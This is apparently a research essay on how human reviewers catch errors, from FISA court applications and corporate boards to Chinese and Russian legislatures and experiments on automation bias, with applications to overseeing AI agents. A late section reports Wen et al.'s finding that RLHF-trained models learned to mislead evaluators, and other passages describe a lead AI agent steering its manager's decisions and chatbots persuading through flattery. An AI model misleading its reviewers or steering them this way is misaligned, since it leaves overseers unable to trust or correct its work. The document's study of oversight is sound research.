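In the best-known case, the FBI obtained permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and renewed it three times. Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, told a Senate committee that the first application contained 7 significant errors or omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last. The allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election relied entirely on reports from Christopher Steele, a paid researcher. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI reasons to doubt those reports, but the agents did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers, so all three renewals left this out. All four applications also omitted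 that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency for years and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

The court's lawyers didn't know the interview had taken place, so they could hardly have asked about it. The presiding judge acted in response to reports of what the FBI had withheld, issuing the order *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (Collyer, 2019). Horowitz would not speculate on whether the court would have refused accurate applications.

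The Page investigation was unusually sensitive, so the Inspector General next looked for similar problems elsewhere. FBI agents must keep a file, called a Woods file, with evidence for every factual claim in an application. The FBI introduced this rule in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) covers 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI couldn't find the original files for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found claims that the file contradicted or did not properly support, an average of about 20 per application. They did not look for evidence outside the files or judge whether any of the problems mattered.

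The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020) argued that few of them did. The department had found supporting evidence elsewhere for many of the disputed claims. It counted 201 minor errors and two material ones, meaning errors capable of influencing the court's decision, and said that neither material error invalidated the court's orders. Three months later it reported more errors. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gave final totals of 205 minor errors and four material ones, the latter in three of the 29 applications. The auditors also found 209 claims whose supporting evidence existed but was missing from the file, and at least 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications.

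Many of the minor errors were trivial (38 were typing mistakes and 42 were wrong dates), but others are harder to dismiss. One application said that a target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, when the file named a country on another continent. The department classed that error as minor. In one of the four errors it classed as material, an application described a target's support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had made the supportive remarks to provoke the police.

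The department was reviewing its own applications, so four may be a low estimate. Its earlier record also gives reason for doubt. Internal reviews of 42 applications, one of which was also among the 29, had listed about 390 problems without classing any as material. About 250 of those came from reviews by FBI lawyers, who had not formally sent their results to the department office responsible for judging materiality. Field offices also knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check, and had time to gather evidence. But the department did sometimes find serious errors itself, and The Washington Times (2020) reported that a department review of 30 applications from 2019 found material errors or omissions in two.

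We can't tell from these audits how often the court catches errors. The Inspector General chose from applications that the court had approved, so the sample includes errors the court missed but none that it caught. If a staff lawyer spotted a false claim in a draft, the government would have corrected the claim or dropped the application before it could enter the sample. The auditors also picked the 29 applications by judgment, not at random, so we can't infer that a tenth of all applications contained a material error.

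The audits show what kind of error gets through. A judge who sees only the application can notice a weak argument, a gap in the facts or an excessive request, but not that a government agent has misreported a document, because the court relies on the government's word that the facts are sound. The court may therefore catch a high share of the first group of defects and almost none of the false facts. A manager who sees only an AI purchasing agent's summary of three quotes has the same difficulty. They may override a third of the agent's choices for good reasons and never find out that it made up one of the prices.

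Reviewers can approve flawed applications even when they can see the evidence. FBI supervisors had access to the Woods files and had to sign a form confirming that the file supported every claim in the application. The Inspector General found that the files generally did not show how thoroughly the supervisors had checked. The supervisors had missed hundreds of errors and gaps before the applications reached the court.

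### What company boards ask for

Company directors can demand far more information from a chief executive than a judge can get from an application, and their minutes record some of these requests. For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues discussed, much as in the take-it-or-leave-it model. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time.

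The boards were less passive than this suggests. They also asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. The low rates per issue are consistent with the high rate per meeting, because a board that steps in on 16% of issues and discusses six at each meeting will step in at least once in about 65% of its meetings.

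Requests for information are worth counting, because a reviewer who asks good questions is paying attention even if they approve everything. An AI-staffed organization could log its reviewers' questions alongside their vetoes. But questions can also become routine, and a request for an update next quarter may involve no scrutiny of the decision at hand. Board minutes also leave out anything a chief executive settled with directors before the meeting, and they don't show whether the approved proposals were good. Companies partly owned by a government may also have unusual boards.

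### A falling rate at the surveillance court

The surveillance court has published override rates that include changes to drafts for longer than most institutions have. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. Its rates combine modifications with full and partial denials. The figures come from EPIC up to 2023, the Administrative Office for 2024 and the Department of Justice for 2025.

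| Year | Applications | Modified | Denied in full or in part | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 310 | 34 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
| 2022 | 358 | 87 | 23 | 31% |
| 2023 | 363 | 78 | 14 | 25% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

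For 2015, when EPIC still used the count of final applications, the rate was 6%. Anyone who missed the change of method would think the court had become four times as strict in one year.

The fall from 32% in 2019 to 26% in 2024 is more interesting, because the counting method stayed the same. The FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions after the Page report, so agents may have prepared their applications more carefully, leaving judges less to change. But the rate barely moved until 2023, and the judges may instead have become less demanding. The mix of cases could also have changed, since the number of applications fell by nearly two-thirds over the same period. In 2025, the rate jumped to 39%. Chance may account for some of the smaller movements, but probably not for a jump of that size.

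The court's statistics are particularly bad at showing whether the FBI's facts became more accurate. The Administrative Office counts a change only if it affects the order, for example by shortening the surveillance or adding a reporting requirement. If the court's questions lead the government to add or correct facts in the application but the order stays the same, the case does not count as modified. The FBI could therefore have halved or doubled its factual errors with little effect on the published rate. Measuring accuracy would require checking a random sample of each year's applications, including the abandoned drafts, against the FBI's files.

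## Records of authoritarian legislatures

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has never voted down a bill, a work report or a nomination in full session, according to Changhao Wei, the legal scholar who founded NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature (Tiezzi, 2023, *Changhao Wei*). By comparison, the surveillance court refuses a few applications and presidents veto a few bills.

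Political scientists often use the term "rubber stamp" for a legislature that never rejects the government's bills. Noble (2015) explains in *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'*, a thesis on the Russian parliament, that a pure rubber stamp would also pass those bills quickly and without changing them. A veto rate of zero doesn't show how quickly bills passed or whether they were amended, so researchers have turned to legislative plans, drafts and final texts.

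The annual session also handles only a small share of Chinese lawmaking. Nearly 3,000 delegates meet for about ten days a year. A Standing Committee of about 170 members, which normally meets every two months, has passed almost 90% of the laws in force. NPC Observer's *FAQs* list one bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, that failed to win a majority in the committee, and four others that the committee shelved indefinitely. A count of lost votes would include only one of these five refusals.

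### Laws that arrive late

The Standing Committee works from five-year plans that list the laws it hopes to pass. In *Authoritarian Gridlock?*, Truex (2018) compared these plans with when the laws passed. Of the laws in the data, 48% did not pass within the planned period, and about 12% took more than ten years, which is not much better than a veto for a ministry that wants a law now. Truex attributes the differences in timing mainly to divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden bursts of public attention.

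These figures don't show that legislators caused the delays. The plans rank laws by how ready they are, and *The Durability of China's Lawmaking Process under Xi Jinping* (2021) describes one class that still needs research and discussion, so some missed deadlines may reflect an optimistic plan. Ministries, provinces and state-owned companies also argue over a draft before it goes to the legislature, so a law can be years late before any legislator sees it.

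NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) covers the 110 bills that passed between 2018 and 2023 and measures only the time they spent inside the legislature. By default, a bill needs three reviews at three separate sessions. Of the 110 bills, 51 passed after three reviews, in an average of 9.8 months, and 36 passed after two, in an average of 4.6 months. Another 19 passed after one review, and four went through more than three.

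The slowest bills were slow for different reasons. A revision of the Securities Law took 56 months, largely because the stock market crashed soon after the first review. An amendment to the Budget Law took 32 months because the Ministry of Finance and the central bank fought over who would manage the national treasury. The ministry had drafted the amendment and, according to NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020), deleted the clause that gave the job to the central bank. Experts and legislators objected, and a later draft restored the clause. The Budget Law delay therefore accompanied a real constraint on the proposer, whereas the stock market crash would have delayed the Securities Law under almost any legislature.

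Delay can also disappear when the leadership wants a law badly enough. The Hong Kong National Security Law of 2020 went through its two reviews in 12 days.

An AI-staffed organization could measure delay more easily than any legislature, since its systems timestamp everything. But if an order waits three weeks for approval, the manager may doubt it or may not have opened it. To distinguish these cases, the log would also need to record whether anyone asked questions or wrote new drafts during that time.

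### How far drafts change

Amendments are better evidence of influence than delay, because the changed text shows what somebody wanted. Yang, Yu and Liu compared 133 Chinese bills from 2008 to 2023 with the laws they became. They measured the changes with a version of edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. They conclude that the National People's Congress has become proactive in shaping laws. Bills changed more when the Communist Party paid attention to them or the public was concerned about them, and less when responsibility was split among many parts of the bureaucracy.

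An earlier study by Jiying Jiang of the University of Macau covered 167 bills from 2008 to 2022, using a text-reuse method to measure how much of a draft's wording survives in the final law. Jiang also found a moderately high level of amendment, which varied widely between bills. But in this study, bills changed more when more ministries and provinces took part at the legislative stage, and Jiang did not confirm an effect of public opinion.

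The two studies cover the same legislature in nearly the same years but disagree about why its bills change. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured, since the number of agencies that take part in a discussion differs from how badly responsibility is divided among them. For now, the studies are better evidence that drafts change than of who or what changes them. Even the estimated amount of change may be somewhat too high, because Jiang left out about 200 packaged revisions that typically made very small changes.

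Both methods also give every word equal weight. Replacing "may" with "must" in a pollution law is a tiny edit that could cost an industry billions, while renumbering the law can alter every page without affecting anyone. Measuring how much an organization's managers edit an AI's reports would have the same flaw.

Jiang dealt with this problem in a later study of 45 government-drafted bills. Each bill had three published texts: the government's draft for public comment, the draft that the Standing Committee released after its first discussion, and the final law. Jiang matched the articles across the three versions and looked for what the study calls reversions, where the final law undoes a substantive change that the government made to an article before sending the bill to the legislature. Jiang found 158 reversions, in 40 of the 45 bills. They were most common in bills on health, safety and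 the environment, and rare in tax bills.

A reversion is stronger evidence than a high edit count, because it shows that a decision the government had approved was overturned in the legislature. But Jiang says the people responsible are difficult to identify and could be legislators, ministries, outside groups or some combination. The government could also have changed its mind.

### Ministries that speak through delegates

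Two of Jiang's case studies suggest that ministries are often behind the changes. In 2004 China's Ministry of Commerce drafted an antitrust law that applied to every industry. Other regulators and state-owned companies persuaded the government's leaders to exempt regulated industries, and the ministry could not stop them. Once the bill reached the legislature, the ministry's allies argued against the exemption again in the Standing Committee, in universities and in the media. The law passed in 2007 without the exemption.

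In the other case, the Ministry of Environmental Protection proposed a tough revision of the Environmental Protection Law, and one of the NPC's committees drafted a much weaker one. The ministry learned how much the committee had removed only when the draft became public, and then published a detailed critique. The legislature made large revisions before passing the law in 2014. Because a ministry had forced a legislative committee to back down, it would be a mistake to count these amendments as a firm stand by the legislature.

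Lü, Liu and Li (2020), in *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, used records from China's national assemblies between 1983 and 2007 to study education policy. Government agencies found delegates to act for them, who formed coalitions and submitted proposals that matched the agencies' aims. The proposals seldom had any direct legal effect. A bill from delegates needs at least thirty of them, or a whole delegation, and even then the body that runs the session almost always sends it to a committee instead of putting it on the agenda. But Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, explain that a large coalition can show the Party's leaders how strongly an agency feels, and this can change policy.

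So the NPC constrains the ministries that draft laws, at least some of the time. Whether its members do so is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from Russia.

### Fights between Russian ministries

Noble explains amendments in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, without assuming that its legislators are independent. Ministries often fail to settle their disputes before a bill reaches the Duma, because they run out of time or because some of them were left out of the discussion, so they continue the dispute through deputies. Noble's *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020) adds that ministers and officials use the legislature to find out what their colleagues are doing. On this account, the Duma could amend every bill it receives even if its deputies had no power of their own.

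The rival account is that deputies win concessions, perhaps because the regime wants to keep the opposition loyal. Both accounts predict delays and amendments, so counting them doesn't show which is right. Noble instead followed individual bills and asked when each one stopped or changed, who wanted that, and in which direction the text moved.

One example is a bill that broadened the legal definition of treason. Russia's security service, the FSB, drafted it, and the government introduced it in December 2008. The staff of Dmitry Medvedev, then the president, blocked it in January 2009 because they thought its wording was too broad. It moved again after Vladimir Putin, whose government had introduced it, returned to the presidency, and the Duma held its first vote on the bill in September 2012, with 449 deputies in favor and none against. The president's staff therefore caused the delay of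 almost four years, though it looks like quiet resistance by deputies.

The Duma then adopted four amendments that changed the text by 37%, measured by comparing how often each word appears in the draft and in the final law. The changes made the bill harsher, whereas concessions to the regime's critics should have made it milder. One change, for example, added an aggravating circumstance for people who take state secrets abroad. Noble suspects that the FSB was updating its own proposal, partly because one of the deputies who sponsored the change had been an FSB officer, but says the evidence is limited.

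Noble also traced 39 bills from the president or the government that failed between 2008 and 2013. Many failed because their contents had moved into another bill, or because the executive had lost interest. In the few cases where deputies had some influence, they were loyal to the regime and raised points of law or parliamentary etiquette.

The most misleading of these failures was a bill to create a state company to invest surplus public funds. Deputies attacked the plan so harshly that the press called their reaction merciless, and the Duma eventually rejected the bill. By then, the Ministry of Economic Development and the central bank had opposed it, the president's staff were reportedly hostile to it, and Putin had publicly called for other solutions more than five months earlier.

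In 1997, before Putin came to power, the government asked the Duma to pass a bill on helping drunk people. The health committee advised deputies to reject it because it would not solve the problem, and only 32% voted in favor. Noble treats this as a real defeat for the government. Because the method can identify such defeats, the lack of similar cases between 2008 and 2013 is more convincing.

Even so, the evidence has gaps. Much of what Noble knows about officials' motives comes from Russian newspapers, and he had too little material on what happened before bills reached the Duma to classify all 39 failures in detail. A deputy who privately persuaded a minister to drop an idea would leave no trace. Proposers may also have anticipated the deputies' reactions, as in the bargaining models, but that explanation requires deputies who would have refused something, and Noble found few signs of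 such deputies.

The official sponsor of a bill or an amendment doesn't reliably show who is behind it either. In *Volodin's Duma*, Noble describes a bill that the Ministry of Finance wrote but had a deputy and a senator introduce, to avoid needing other ministries' consent first. In another case, a newspaper reported that deputies had voiced "unexpected criticism" of a bill about a bank for the defense industry, but the objections came from the Ministry of Defense and a state corporation.

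The Duma's procedures still matter because having to hold several votes gives officials who weren't consulted on a bill time to find it and object. Williamson and Magaloni describe a bill on tax crimes that Putin sent to the Duma after his own government had rejected the idea. It became law, but the wait gave other officials a chance to slow it down and amend it. A review step can therefore constrain a proposer even if the reviewers would approve anything.

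This protection depends on the procedure being slow. *Putin's MPs* (Asanova and Belova, 2023) reports that deputies began voting unanimously and passed laws twice as fast after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Meduza's *Russia just rushed through a law to lift limits on borrowing* describes a bill letting the government exceed the spending caps and borrowing limits in its approved budget. The prime minister submitted it at the start of a week, and by midweek the Duma had passed it in all three readings on a single day. Under Noble's theory, faster votes could mean that ministries now disagree less or that they settle their disputes elsewhere. They could also mean that officials no longer dare to object. In each case, people outside the government have less time to notice a bad bill.

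### What the records leave out

Even if all of this evidence is accepted, one can doubt that such legislatures provide much control, partly because amendments cluster on subjects where the leadership tolerates disagreement. Wei credits NPC delegates with representing citizens' interests on "nonsensitive issues". In Vietnam, ministers face public hearings in the legislature, but Williamson and Magaloni report that these rarely touch subjects the Communist Party controls closely. Jiang's sample has a related weakness. The government had published its own early draft for only 45 of 92 comparable bills, and relatively few of those 45 concerned foreign affairs and security, so a high rate of reversion in food and pollution laws is weak evidence of how the legislature would treat a police law.

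The leadership also influences which bills get drafted. A small group of senior officials effectively sets the Standing Committee's agenda and decides when each bill goes to a vote. The committee must also ask the Party's leaders for instructions on major issues. A law that the leaders oppose will probably never be drafted and so won't appear in a study of drafts.

Some scholars think authoritarian legislatures exist to keep the regime in power. Gandhi argues that dictators use them to organize concessions to potential opponents, a strategy known as co-optation. Other researchers stress that legislators tell the ruler what citizens are angry about before anyone protests. In both theories, legislators can affect policy, but the ruler decides how much. *Mutual Restraint in Nondemocratic Legislatures* (Hummel 2026) likewise finds that a legislature's strength depends on how strictly the regime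 enforces limits on what deputies may do.

In a more hopeful theory, legislatures help rulers share power with other members of the elite, who can use them to monitor the ruler. But evidence that this arrangement is stabilizing remains limited, according to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025). This is partly because authoritarian governments make decisions out of sight, as Gandhi, Noble and Svolik discuss in their introduction to a 2020 collection on the subject.

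Many of these legislatures also lack the staff and committees to examine bills closely. Williamson and Magaloni used expert ratings of authoritarian regimes with active legislatures between 1946 and 2010, counting each year of a regime as one case. In more than 80% of cases, the rules required a legislative vote to pass a law, and regimes usually followed them. But legislators had paid policy staff in just under a third of cases, and only a small share of the legislatures had strong committees that were active in shaping policy.

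Finally, a reviewer may constrain only some of the institutions it deals with. Wei thinks the NPC has gained power over other state institutions under Xi Jinping because the Party uses it to make sure they carry out its decisions. If that is right, the ministries face stricter review than before, but the Party does not. Similarly, a company might have a lead AI agent that briefs the human manager on every proposal from the agents below it. If the manager refuses whatever the lead agent advises against, the override rate may be high even though the lead agent is in control.

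### A log with no refusals

Suppose an AI-staffed organization handles 1,000 proposals in a quarter and its managers refuse none. The agents withdraw 40 proposals after managers ask awkward questions, and another 110 pass with changes. The override rate is 0% if the organization counts only refusals, 11% if it adds amendments, and 15% if it also adds withdrawals. The last figure seems the fairest, but only if the managers were responsible for the changes.

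In a company run by several agents, some of the changes attributed to managers may have come from another agent. A finance agent might object to the purchasing agent's orders and put its objections in the manager's approval notes, much as a Russian ministry might ask a deputy to propose an amendment. If 90 of the 110 changes began this way, the managers caused 20 changes and 40 withdrawals, or 6% of all proposals. The other 90 changes may still have been improvements, but they aren't evidence of human control.

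To determine who caused an amendment, the organization would need to keep the early drafts and every comment, and note who raised the point first, because the manager's name on the amendment isn't enough. Even those records could mislead if a manager thought of an objection independently but wrote it down after the agent did. This is another reason to have reviewers write down their view before they see the AI's.

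In Noble's work on Russia, harsh criticism from deputies tended to come when the executive was divided. The organization could therefore also look separately at proposals on which all its agents agreed. If managers never question or change those proposals, they may be relying on the agents to tell them when something is wrong, unless an independent check of a sample finds that the agents are nearly always right when they agree.

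## Experiments on whether people catch automated errors

The records of courts and legislatures show what reviewers changed, but seldom which of the proposals they reviewed were wrong. An experimenter can solve this problem by deciding beforehand which automated advice will be wrong, then having participants judge a series of cases with that advice. Counting how often participants reject wrong advice and correct advice directly gives the hit rate, h, and the false override rate, f, respectively.

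### Missed events and wrong instructions

The design goes back to aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students flew a simulated plane with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six.

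Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, so they responded correctly only about 35% of the time. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, people can doubt a system in general and still fail to check it in a particular case.

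Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

An override rate can reflect only commission errors. If an AI bookkeeper fails to flag a suspicious payment, the manager has no proposal to refuse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical research, describes a recent example from breast screening in the British health service. Ten readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without AI but only 39% with it. (The study was small, and its organizers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.)

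### Doctors with bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose 22 of them to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

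The physicians with altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the harm in the three altered cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points. If all of the harm fell on the altered cases, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training course helped, because every physician had taken it. However, the 20 hours of training did not solve the problem.

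Experience somewhat protects people against accepting automated errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
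|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms in the second group. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many they would have misjudged without one. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers.

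*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had too few readers to prove that experts are immune to this bias, and the experts in the mammography experiment clearly weren't.

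### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both h and f. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, and to explain each answer briefly.

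The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the questions, and when they did, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. People without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right, so some people who accepted a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's effect on accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People who could consult it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Their confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

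In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table gives the hit rates and false override rates from all three experiments. The last two columns give the override rate, R = e·h + (1 − e)·f, for an AI that is wrong half the time, roughly as in the experiments, and for one that is wrong 5% of the time.

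| Condition | Hit rate (h) | False override rate (f) | Override rate if 50% of answers are wrong | Override rate if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20% | 7% | 14% | 8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 28% | 33% | 30% | 32% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 25% | 10% |

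Pay and feedback led reviewers to catch twice as many wrong answers and reject about a third fewer correct ones. When half of the answers are wrong, this raises the override rate from 16% to 25%. But when only 5% are wrong, it lowers the rate from 13% to 10%, because correct answers are so much more common. With these figures, the rate falls whenever the AI's error rate is below about 17%. An owner who watched only the override rate might then think that the reviewers had become careless. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which is doubtful, but it shows that better reviewing can lower the override rate.

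Time pressure had the opposite effect. People rejected more answers, but mostly correct ones, so they had a higher override rate and worse judgment. (The change in how well they told good advice from bad was not statistically significant, and some of the rejections may come from people who ran out of time.)

People who reject a wrong answer don't always correct it. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, replaced its answer with the right one 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. More than a quarter of the justified overrides replaced one error with another. This problem affects amendments more than vetoes.

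A reviewer who isn't sure can also decline to decide, perhaps by passing the case to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the AI they used almost always got these wrong. In the first experiment, people said they didn't know 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In a later one, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The drop in "don't know" answers was just as large when the AI's answer appeared unrequested, which is closer to how a reviewer sees proposals in an approval queue.

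Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI unreliable to rule out sensible reasons for deferring to it, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Someone who had good experiences with AI might reasonably have followed it, and the experiment can't distinguish that person from someone who would follow any advice.

### When people reject good advice

Other experiments find the opposite problem, that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Shaw and Nave contrast it with a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's in structured tasks.

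*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice, which happened in fewer than 10% of cases. Part of the difference could arise because people who mostly receive correct advice have more chances to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

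Doctors may also underuse good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors might have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

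Whether people see an AI's mistakes seems to strongly affect how much they trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. Before the final conversation, the model had always argued for the right answer in some conditions and always for the wrong answer in others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad record did not make the model less persuasive. People tended to start with high trust and lose it only when they saw evidence of errors.

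Many reviewers in an AI-staffed organization would get little such evidence. A manager who approves a supplier may not learn for a year, or ever, that another would have been cheaper. Over-acceptance therefore seems the more likely problem in routine work, and aversion seems more likely after a visible blunder. If an AI orders 400 chairs for a café with 20 seats, its managers may refuse almost everything it proposes. The override rate would fall over the following months as they stopped refusing good orders, and this fall could be harmless.

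How easily people can check the advice may matter too. Sánchez reports a large Swedish trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helped here but not with written diagnoses because a mark on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose may take as much reasoning as making one.

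The same reviewer can accept too much bad advice and reject too much good advice. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues criticize the common idea that people should accept an AI's advice about as often as it is right. If an AI gets 80 of 100 decisions right, a reviewer who overrides 20 meets that standard. But if the reviewer picks those 20 at random, they will catch only about 4 of the 20 errors and reject about 16 sound decisions.

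### When the AI learns from approval

The experimenters in these studies controlled the wrong advice, so the AI could not learn what people would accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tests a model that could, because it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether the model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct.

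After the training, the models were more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. Rejections fell because the models had learned to produce answers that looked acceptable, though nobody had meant to teach them to mislead.

A 24-point drop in the hit rate would be serious for an organization whose AI is wrong 10% of the time. If its reviewers started with a hit rate of 70% and a false override rate of 1%, the override rate would fall from 7.9% to 5.5%, while uncaught errors would rise from 3% to 5.4% of decisions. However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were short of time, and reviewers who could test the code thoroughly might be harder to mislead. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and newer models could be either more honest or more persuasive.

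Later research suggests that approval is still a poor guide to accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them more often than other people would. They also describe real conversations that users rated favorably even though the users' beliefs, values or actions had become less in line with reality. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. None of this work repeats Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison.

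### Attempts to raise the hit rate

The combination of pay and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the most effective remedy among those with clear numbers, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so they can't tell which one caused the improvement.

The other experiments suggest that the feedback was mainly responsible. Marcoccia and colleagues used only money, paying 10 cents for a correct answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one. This raised correct answers among people with AI from about 10% to about 15%, still far below the 27% to 33% that people managed without AI. In the experiments where people had to ask for advice, they also asked less often when money was at stake. Feedback is hard to provide at work because someone has to know the right answer soon after the reviewer decides, and an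 organization that always knew it would have little need for the reviewer.

There is weaker evidence that accountability helps people catch errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Requiring managers to sign each approval may therefore achieve little if it doesn't change how responsible they feel. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so an organization shouldn't rely on its reviewers' accounts of what they checked.

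Buçinca and colleagues found that people accept wrong AI answers less often when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues warn that, on its own, this procedure can also lead people to reject too much good advice. When the AI is seldom wrong, even a small increase in such rejections can cancel the benefit. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of decisions and the procedure raises the share of errors that reviewers catch by 20 percentage points. Reviewers then catch 4 more errors per 1,000 decisions. But if the share of correct decisions they reject rises by just 0.4 points, they also reject about 4 more correct decisions. The procedure also takes time, since a reviewer who forms an independent view of every case repeats much of the AI's work. That may be worthwhile for dismissals and large payments but probably isn't for stationery orders.

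One way to help people correct automated errors is to make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. If a manager can approve an order with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it, the manager will approve some orders to avoid the form.

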